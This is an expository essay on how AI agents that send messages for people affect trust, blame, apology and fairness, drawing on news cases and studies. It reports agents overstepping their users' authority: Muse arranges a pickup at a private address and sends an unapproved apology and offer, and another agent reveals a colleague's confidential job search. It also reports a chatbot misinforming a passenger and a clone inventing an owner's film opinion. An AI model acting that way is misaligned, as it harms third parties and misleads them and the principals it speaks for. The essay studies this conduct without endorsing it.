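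*AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020) compared successful and failed conversations between people using either a standard messaging app or one that suggested smart replies. When a conversation failed, participants who had used smart replies held their partner less responsible and assigned some of the responsibility to the AI. When it succeeded, they gave the credit to the people, not the AI. The presence of smart replies also increased trust between the two people.

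This fits the weaker evidence that an AI label makes a message of blame less damaging to its sender. It may not apply to agents, though, because the partners in the experiment chose every reply they sent and the AI only suggested some. A recipient could more plausibly blame an agent that writes and sends messages by itself, but may also blame the person who decided to let it do so.

Recipients can blame an AI for a message only if they know it was involved. Robb's buyer gave the bad rating to Robb's account, and neither Constantin nor the Associated Press mentions whether the buyer knew about Muse at the time. If he didn't, he had no reason to blame anyone but Robb. Telling people about an agent may therefore reduce the blame its principal gets for bad messages, though it may also reduce the credit he gets for good ones. Nobody has tested whether the two effects balance out.

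### Whether "my agent did it" is an excuse

A principal who says "my agent did it" may be answering an accusation of lying or one of carelessness. If the buyer thinks Robb lied about being at home, the excuse is a complete answer, because Robb didn't write the message or know about it. If the buyer complains that Robb wasted the buyer's evening, the excuse explains what happened but also admits that Robb let software make appointments for him without monitoring it.

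People use agents partly to avoid checking every message, so they can't always be blamed for not checking. A principal who read every message would save little time, and people who must approve everything may start approving by reflex, as Axios reported of Meta's executives. It seems fairer to expect a principal to check messages that could put someone else's money, time or privacy at risk. That would include a message arranging a pickup at a private address, which involves all three, but not a reply confirming that a keyboard is black.

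Robb had some excuse even by this standard. Meta says that Muse checks with users before sensitive actions, and most people would count giving a stranger their home address as one, so Robb has a reasonable complaint against Meta. But the buyer dealt with Robb, and he can accept that the setting was confusing and still expect Robb to put things right. Robb told the Associated Press that he had gone into the experiment "like a guinea pig", but the buyer was also part of it and hadn't volunteered.

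The excuse also gets weaker each time. After the first incident, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without asking him, and he later disconnected it from most of his apps. If he had changed nothing and a second buyer had waited outside, he could no longer have said he didn't expect it.

Kyle Wild, a software engineer who lets an agent text his friends and colleagues, told the New York Times that human employees make mistakes too. They do, but their employer usually has to make up for the mistakes they make at work. Companies have had little success in avoiding the same responsibility for their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

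### Putting things right

The first attempt to make amends with Robb's buyer was another message sent by an agent. Robb hadn't endorsed the apology, so it wasn't evidence that he was sorry. It also included an offer to try again, which Robb hadn't approved either. The buyer could have made a second wasted journey if he had accepted at once.

Muse told Robb that the false reply was "on me". A colleague who says this accepts some harm to her reputation, and perhaps to her job. Muse had nothing to lose by taking the blame, and doing so didn't help the buyer.

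The Associated Press reports that Robb and the buyer eventually made amends but doesn't say how, so the case doesn't show what worked. Research on trust between people offers some guidance. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues had participants judge a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of not knowing the tax rules, but a denial worked better when the applicant was accused of breaking them on purpose. People seem to accept that someone can learn to do better, but to take an admission of dishonesty as a sign of lasting bad character.

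An agent's error can raise both doubts, and an honest principal can answer each. Robb could truthfully say that he had not lied about being at home, and he could apologise for leaving Muse unsupervised. The apology matters because a denial alone would sound as if he thought the error had nothing to do with him.

The recipient also has to believe the denial. Anyone who regrets a rude email or a bad bargain can now blame an agent, and the recipient usually can't check. Robb had a screenshot of Muse's report, which helps, although people can fake screenshots. Honouring the agent's promise is more convincing, because someone who invented the story to escape a bad bargain would gain nothing by keeping to the bargain. Robb could have taken the keyboard to the buyer's home and sold it at the low price. Heyneman, a founder, couldn't afford to honour a promise of 24,000 francs and had little to offer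 except an early and honest explanation.

It would also help if the principal told the recipient that he has switched off "always allow". She can't see the change herself, so she would otherwise have to assume that the next message could be just as unreliable.

A broken confidence is harder to repair, because nobody can make Ruth's manager forget that she is looking for another job. Anna can apologise in person, tell Ruth exactly what the agent revealed and to whom, and cut off its access to her inbox, but that may not remove what it has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has seen. Ruth may well forgive Anna, who never meant to tell anyone, but she might wait to share her next secret in person.

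## Agents that speak for someone over many conversations

Ruth can keep a secret from Anna's agent by waiting to tell Anna in person. A colleague who emails Anna several times a day can't wait so easily. If her agent answers most of his emails, he will deal with the agent far more often than with her. This is *standing representation*, in which an agent handles many exchanges for its principal over time.

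Some companies already use AI agents to speak for them. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart and close deals in days rather than weeks or months, according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. A personal agent could handle someone's correspondence in a similar way, once its user has given it standing permission and stopped checking its messages.

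Over many exchanges, the recipient gets to know the agent. After Anna's agent has sent fifty prompt, cheerful replies from her address, her colleague Tom can predict fairly well how the next one will read, although Anna herself may be slow and blunt. He learns something about her when a message leads to something only she can do. If the agent writes that she will comment on his budget by Friday, and her comments arrive that day, she has kept the promise. But if the messages are all about meeting times and shared files, he may learn almost nothing about her in a year.

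Meanwhile, Anna knows less and less about what she has supposedly said to him.

### A conversation that Anna never saw

Suppose Tom emails Anna to say that his father is dying and that he can't finish a report before April. Her agent replies kindly and moves the deadline, and Anna doesn't see the exchange. Two weeks later, Tom stops her in the corridor and thanks her for being so understanding.

She could say "of course" and hope he doesn't go on, but she would be pretending to remember a conversation she never had. She could ask him to remind her, which would suggest that she had forgotten about his father. Or she could admit that her agent wrote the reply, and he would learn that he had confided in software. Only the admission would be honest, but it would have hurt him less if she had made it on the first day.

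When two people talk directly, they both remember what was said and rely on that shared memory the next time. Tom thinks he and Anna have such a memory, but her agent was speaking for her. His mistake can cause trouble even when nothing sad has happened, for example if he plans his spending around a figure the agent gave him in March.

Anna could read everything afterwards. If the agent sends and receives 60 messages a day and she spends 20 seconds on each, that takes 20 minutes a day, which is manageable but uses up some of the time she wanted to save. A summary would be quicker to read, but an agent that treated Tom's email as a scheduling matter might report only that the deadline had moved.

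She also can't count on other people to tell her when something is wrong. In Liu and colleagues' interviews about social media clones, the owners all said they would take responsibility for a clone's mistakes and sort them out in person. But most of their friends said they would mention a mistake only if it was serious and they were close to the owner, because the conversation would be awkward. Small mistakes could therefore build up for months without the owner knowing to apologise for them.

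One such error occurred in the study, where the researchers used GPT-4 and 100 of each owner's messages to build a clone. A friend asked one clone to name the worst film it had ever watched, and it answered *The Room*, a popular choice online. The friend knew the owner had never seen it, but a new acquaintance would probably have believed the answer and might have brought it up later.

### Trust borrowed from a manager

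Some executives, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, have released AI versions of themselves. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what people would think of a *manager clone*, an agent trained on a manager's communications and decisions to stand in for that manager. They held six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers from industries such as design, healthcare and government. Participants recalled times when a manager's presence or absence had mattered, then imagined a clone in the manager's place and wrote a short story about it. They then acted out how they would respond to each other's stories.

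Participants expected workers to give a clone some of the trust that its manager had earned. One manager thought people would be more open with a clone than with a generic agent, because they would be talking to someone they knew. He also preferred a clone to a human stand-in, who might distort what the manager meant.

That trust depended on the clone representing the manager faithfully, and workers doubted that they could tell whether it did. Two said they often wouldn't know whether a message came from the manager or the agent, or whether the agent was passing on their own contributions accurately. Another drew a story in which the clone failed to recall a conversation she had had with her real manager. This is the reverse of Anna's problem, because the agent is the one that doesn't remember.

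A clone also gives a manager fewer chances to earn more trust. Workers accepted a clone that relayed information or filled in during an absence, but if it took over their one-to-one meetings, they would conclude that they weren't worth the manager's time. "Why would I respect you?" one worker asked. A manager wrote a story in which he speaks to his staff so rarely that he can't remember new employees' names. Those employees would have another reason to distrust the clone, because they never had a relationship with him that could lead them to trust it.

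Managers worried about the problems they might return to after an agent had spoken for them. One imagined having "carried a lot of blame for things your agent said". Another feared that if he overruled his clone, his team might have to reverse course completely after several wasted meetings.

An agent's behaviour can also affect how people see the person it speaks for. Liu and colleagues draw on research by Endacott and Leonardi, who found that people either take the behaviour of someone else's agent as confirming what they already thought of that person, let it change their view, or keep the agent and the person separate. The interviewees expected a clone to influence them more when they hardly knew its owner. One felt "catfished", or tricked by a false online identity, because the clone was so much friendlier than the real person.

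Some owners thought they might start behaving more like their clones, partly to improve themselves and partly to seem consistent. If Anna did this, Tom's beliefs about her would become more accurate, but only because she was imitating her clone.

Interviews and design exercises can show what people worry about and why, but not how common a worry is or how far trust would fall if it came true. Hu and colleagues also encouraged participants to go beyond today's technology, and they treat the exaggerations in the stories as evidence of what people assume about management, not as predictions. The friends in the social media study did talk to a clone, so the invented film was a mistake the clone actually made. But they knew it was a clone and had only five minutes with it, and all 32 participants were under 35.

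### What managers would hand over

Raveendhran and colleagues measured how much managers would let an AI assistant communicate for them. In the first three studies, participants chose a percentage from 0 (always communicate directly) to 100 (always use the assistant). In the fourth, they chose either direct communication or the assistant for each of six topics.

| Participants | Comparison | Average share delegated | Difference in standard deviations |
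|---|---|---|---|
| 206 managers | AI assistant, against an even split | 44% and 50% | 0.19 |
| 1,199 adults, nearly all employed, imagining they were managers | AI that wrote a warm email, against one that wrote a distant email | 32% and 22% | 0.35 |
| The same 1,199 adults | AI that managers could fully control, against one they couldn't | 29% and 24% | 0.16 |
| 302 managers | AI assistant, against a human assistant | 41% and 49% | 0.27 |
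| 599 managers | Sensitive topics, against operational topics | 31% and 71% | 0.83 |

(The paper uses another measure of effect size for the 1,199 adults, so those two figures come from its averages and standard deviations.)

Care affected people's willingness to use the assistant more than control did. In the first study, 53% of managers gave the need to show care as a reason for not using it, and 28% mentioned control. In the second, participants saw an email that ChatGPT had written to an employee who felt overwhelmed. A warm email increased their willingness to use the AI about twice as much as letting managers control the AI did.

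The third study described routine communication such as schedule updates. Managers thought an AI assistant would show their staff less care than a human assistant would, and this partly explained why they delegated less to it. They did not expect to have significantly less control with the AI.

Managers were only about seven percentage points more reluctant to delegate this communication to AI than to a human assistant. Even with a human assistant, they wanted to handle slightly more than half of it themselves. The managers in the first study were also willing to let AI collect feedback 44% of the time.

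The topic made the largest difference. In the fourth study, the managers believed they were leading a real online team and chose whether to collect members' feedback by calling each person on Zoom or having an AI assistant do it. On average, they chose the assistant for 71% of operational topics, such as setting deadlines, but for only 31% of sensitive ones, such as bullying by teammates.

The researchers measured what senders expect, not how staff react, but they cite earlier findings that people worry less about being judged, and disclose more, when dealing with technology. An employee might therefore find it easier to report bullying to software than to a manager. Some participants in the clone workshops also imagined agents as a safer way for workers to raise complaints. The employee might still think less of a manager who never asked about the bullying in person.

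Managers and staff may also disagree about which conversations are routine. A worker in the workshops valued weekly updates to her boss as a chance to build rapport and show what her work had achieved, although most managers would probably call them operational. A company vice-president thought a clone could run all the sessions for new employees, which he found repetitive. A worker with less than two years' experience said those sessions were when she would most want a real person. Managers who delegate all the meetings they find repetitive may give up some that their staff value most.

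People outside management may be more willing to delegate messages. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI and found them more willing to delegate communication and travel than tasks related to work or health. But participants often wanted AI to do much of a task while they kept the final decision, which someone with a standing agent gives up for most messages.

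### Similar trust in less time

Delegation can also be useful. When a recipient mainly wants a prompt, clear answer, an agent can give one while its principal is asleep or in a meeting. Automated messages may also restart contact that people then continue themselves. One manager in the clone workshops said an automated birthday note had revived his relationship with a former teammate.

Some of the strongest evidence that AI needn't damage trust comes from two experiments with 1,637 people in the United States, reported in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025). The experiments used a *trust game*, in which one player has 10 points, each worth 10 cents in real money, and can send any number of them to a second player. The experimenters triple whatever she sends, and the second player decides how much to give back. If she sends all 10 and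 he returns half of the resulting 30, she ends up with 15, but if he returns nothing, she loses all 10. The number of points she sends measures her trust.

Before the first player decided, the second player wrote a message to persuade her to trust him. About half of the writers had an AI tool that suggested text as they typed. They could accept or ignore its suggestions, and they decided what to send.

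In the first experiment, 602 people each read one message. Some knew that the writer could use the tool, some knew that he couldn't, and others knew only that he might have used it. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many points they sent or how much they said they trusted the writer. In the second experiment, 493 people each read eight messages from different writers. They sent slightly fewer points to writers with the tool, but access to the tool explained only about 1% of the variation in points, and their stated trust was no lower. Telling them whether the writer had used AI made no significant difference.

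Writers with the tool also spent less time on their messages, so they gained more trust per minute. In the second experiment, this advantage held whether or not readers had been told about the AI, but in the first it was significant only when readers hadn't been told.

These results seem to conflict with the disclosure penalty. The reader may have mainly wanted to know whether the writer would return her money, and not needed him to care about her. She may also have thought it acceptable to use a tool that the experimenters had provided. In the first experiment, she learned only that the writer *could* use AI, not how much of the message it had written.

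Purcell and colleagues limit their conclusions to brief interactions between strangers. They point out that repeated use could strengthen trust if it made communication faster and clearer, or weaken it if people relied on AI too much. They did not assess whether the writers deserved the trust they received.

All of these messages were AI-assisted. Messages written entirely by an agent may do a little worse, because writers who took more of their words from the AI tended to receive fewer points. But this pattern was weak, and it was not statistically significant in the first experiment. Most writers used either very little AI text or almost only AI text, so we can't tell much about the cases in between.

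Trust per minute is also a poor measure of success for an agent, because it can rise while the other player trusts the writer less. Suppose a writer spends four minutes on a message and receives 6 points, or 1.5 per minute. With AI, he spends two minutes and receives 5 points, or 2.5 per minute. If an agent writes for him, he might spend six seconds and receive only 1 point, but that would be 10 points per minute.

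### Fairness when people decide in advance

People may treat others more fairly when they give an agent instructions beforehand. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch tested this in *Social decisions and fairness change* (2018) with two games in which one player divides 20 lottery tickets with another. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing in the *ultimatum game*, but the first still keeps his share in the *impunity game*.

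In the first experiment, 197 people made offers. Those who set the amount for an agent to offer gave 7.2 tickets on average, while those who played directly gave 6.4. In the second, 198 people received an unfair offer of 2 or 3 tickets. Those who had told an agent in advance which offers to accept accepted the unfair offer 39% of the time, compared with 62% for those who played directly.

De Melo and colleagues interpret both results as signs of greater concern for fairness, but the other person would experience them very differently. She would get a better offer from someone who used an agent, but a firmer refusal if her own offer was poor. In a later experiment, people facing a tough opponent were also less likely to reach an agreement when they negotiated through an agent.

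People may be fairer when they use an agent mainly because they have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible offer, rather than because the agent is an AI. Deciding in advance requires a rule, and an even split is an obvious one. People also became fairer when the researchers asked them to decide in advance without an agent.

This result is encouraging because a principal with a standing agent makes many decisions this way. It also fits *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, a paper about a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. But the paper notes that the effects of using agents seem to depend on the situation.

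The agents in the 2018 experiments also did exactly what their principals had specified. An agent told only to "get a good price" has to choose its own tactics, and its principal may never think about what would be fair. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people may change which negotiating tactics they endorse, often dramatically, after interacting with an artificial agent, so a principal who starts with generous instructions might make them harsher after a few bad bargains.

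Using an agent can also reduce people's goodwill toward the principal. In the first experiment by de Melo and colleagues, people offered 7.3 tickets to a person but only 6.3 to an agent that represented one, even though a person would get the tickets either way. Newer agents may avoid this. Researchers call people's tendency to cooperate less with machines the *machine penalty*, and *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that agents built on language models can overcome it if they act fairly, but not if they act selfishly or altruistically.

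### When neither person reads the messages

Suppose Anna buys packaging from a supplier called Marta, and both use agents. Over a year, the agents exchange 400 polite messages about orders and deliveries, and neither woman reads any of them. Anyone who read the messages would think Anna and Marta got on well, but the two women have hardly any opinion of each other.

Anna may not trust Marta. She is vulnerable, because she can't ship her products if Marta's boxes don't arrive, but trust also requires her to be willing to be vulnerable. If her agent chose the supplier and agreed to the terms, she may never have decided to depend on Marta, though she does trust her agent to decide whom she depends on.

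Trust between the two women could still grow from what happens outside the messages. If the boxes arrive on time and Anna pays her invoices, each has evidence that the other is competent and keeps her word, but neither learns much about whether the other would treat her kindly if she were in difficulty. If they had worked together for ten years before getting agents, they could rely on what they learned about each other then, though it would gradually become out of date.

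They would learn most when something went wrong. If the agents ordered 500 boxes instead of 50, and Marta took back the extra 450 at her own expense, Anna would have good evidence of Marta's goodwill, as long as Marta made the decision herself.

Mistakes like this are more likely to get through when nobody reads the messages. Suppose a person who reads an order notices a wrong quantity four times out of five. If Anna reads the order before it goes out and Marta reads it when it arrives, both will miss the mistake only once in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If only Marta reads the order, she will miss the mistake once in five. If neither reads it, they depend on the agents to catch the mistake, and two agents built on the same model may well miss the same ones.

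The terms of a deal are also hard to interpret. Wheeler and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which consumers whose agents ran on weaker models systematically lost money in negotiations with other agents. If Anna gets a poor price, she might think Marta is greedy when Marta just has better software. She would sometimes be right to blame Marta, since Imas, Lee and Misra found that agents bargain differently depending on who instructed them. But she would need to compare many deals to tell the two explanations apart.

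A bargain between two agents may be no less fair than one between two people. In the ticket experiment, people offered about 0.8 tickets more when they acted through an agent and about 0.9 fewer when they faced one. If these effects add up, they nearly cancel out, and agents would make each other about as generous an offer as people do.

Anna and Marta could also reduce how much they need to trust each other. They could agree on a maximum order, require a person to approve anything above it, and keep a log that both can read. Each would then have less to lose if the other's agent made a mistake or the other turned out to be dishonest. These precautions are sensible for buying boxes, but a limit on orders doesn't give either of them a reason to think well of the other.

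The arrangement becomes risky when only one of them starts reading the messages. Suppose Marta finds a year of friendly messages and writes to Anna herself to say that she is ill and may have to close the business. Anna's agent replies with sympathy and asks whether this will affect Thursday's delivery. Marta can't tell that Anna hasn't seen her message, and Anna doesn't know that Marta is now writing herself. An agent that handles orders should therefore pass a message like this to the person it represents and let that person reply.
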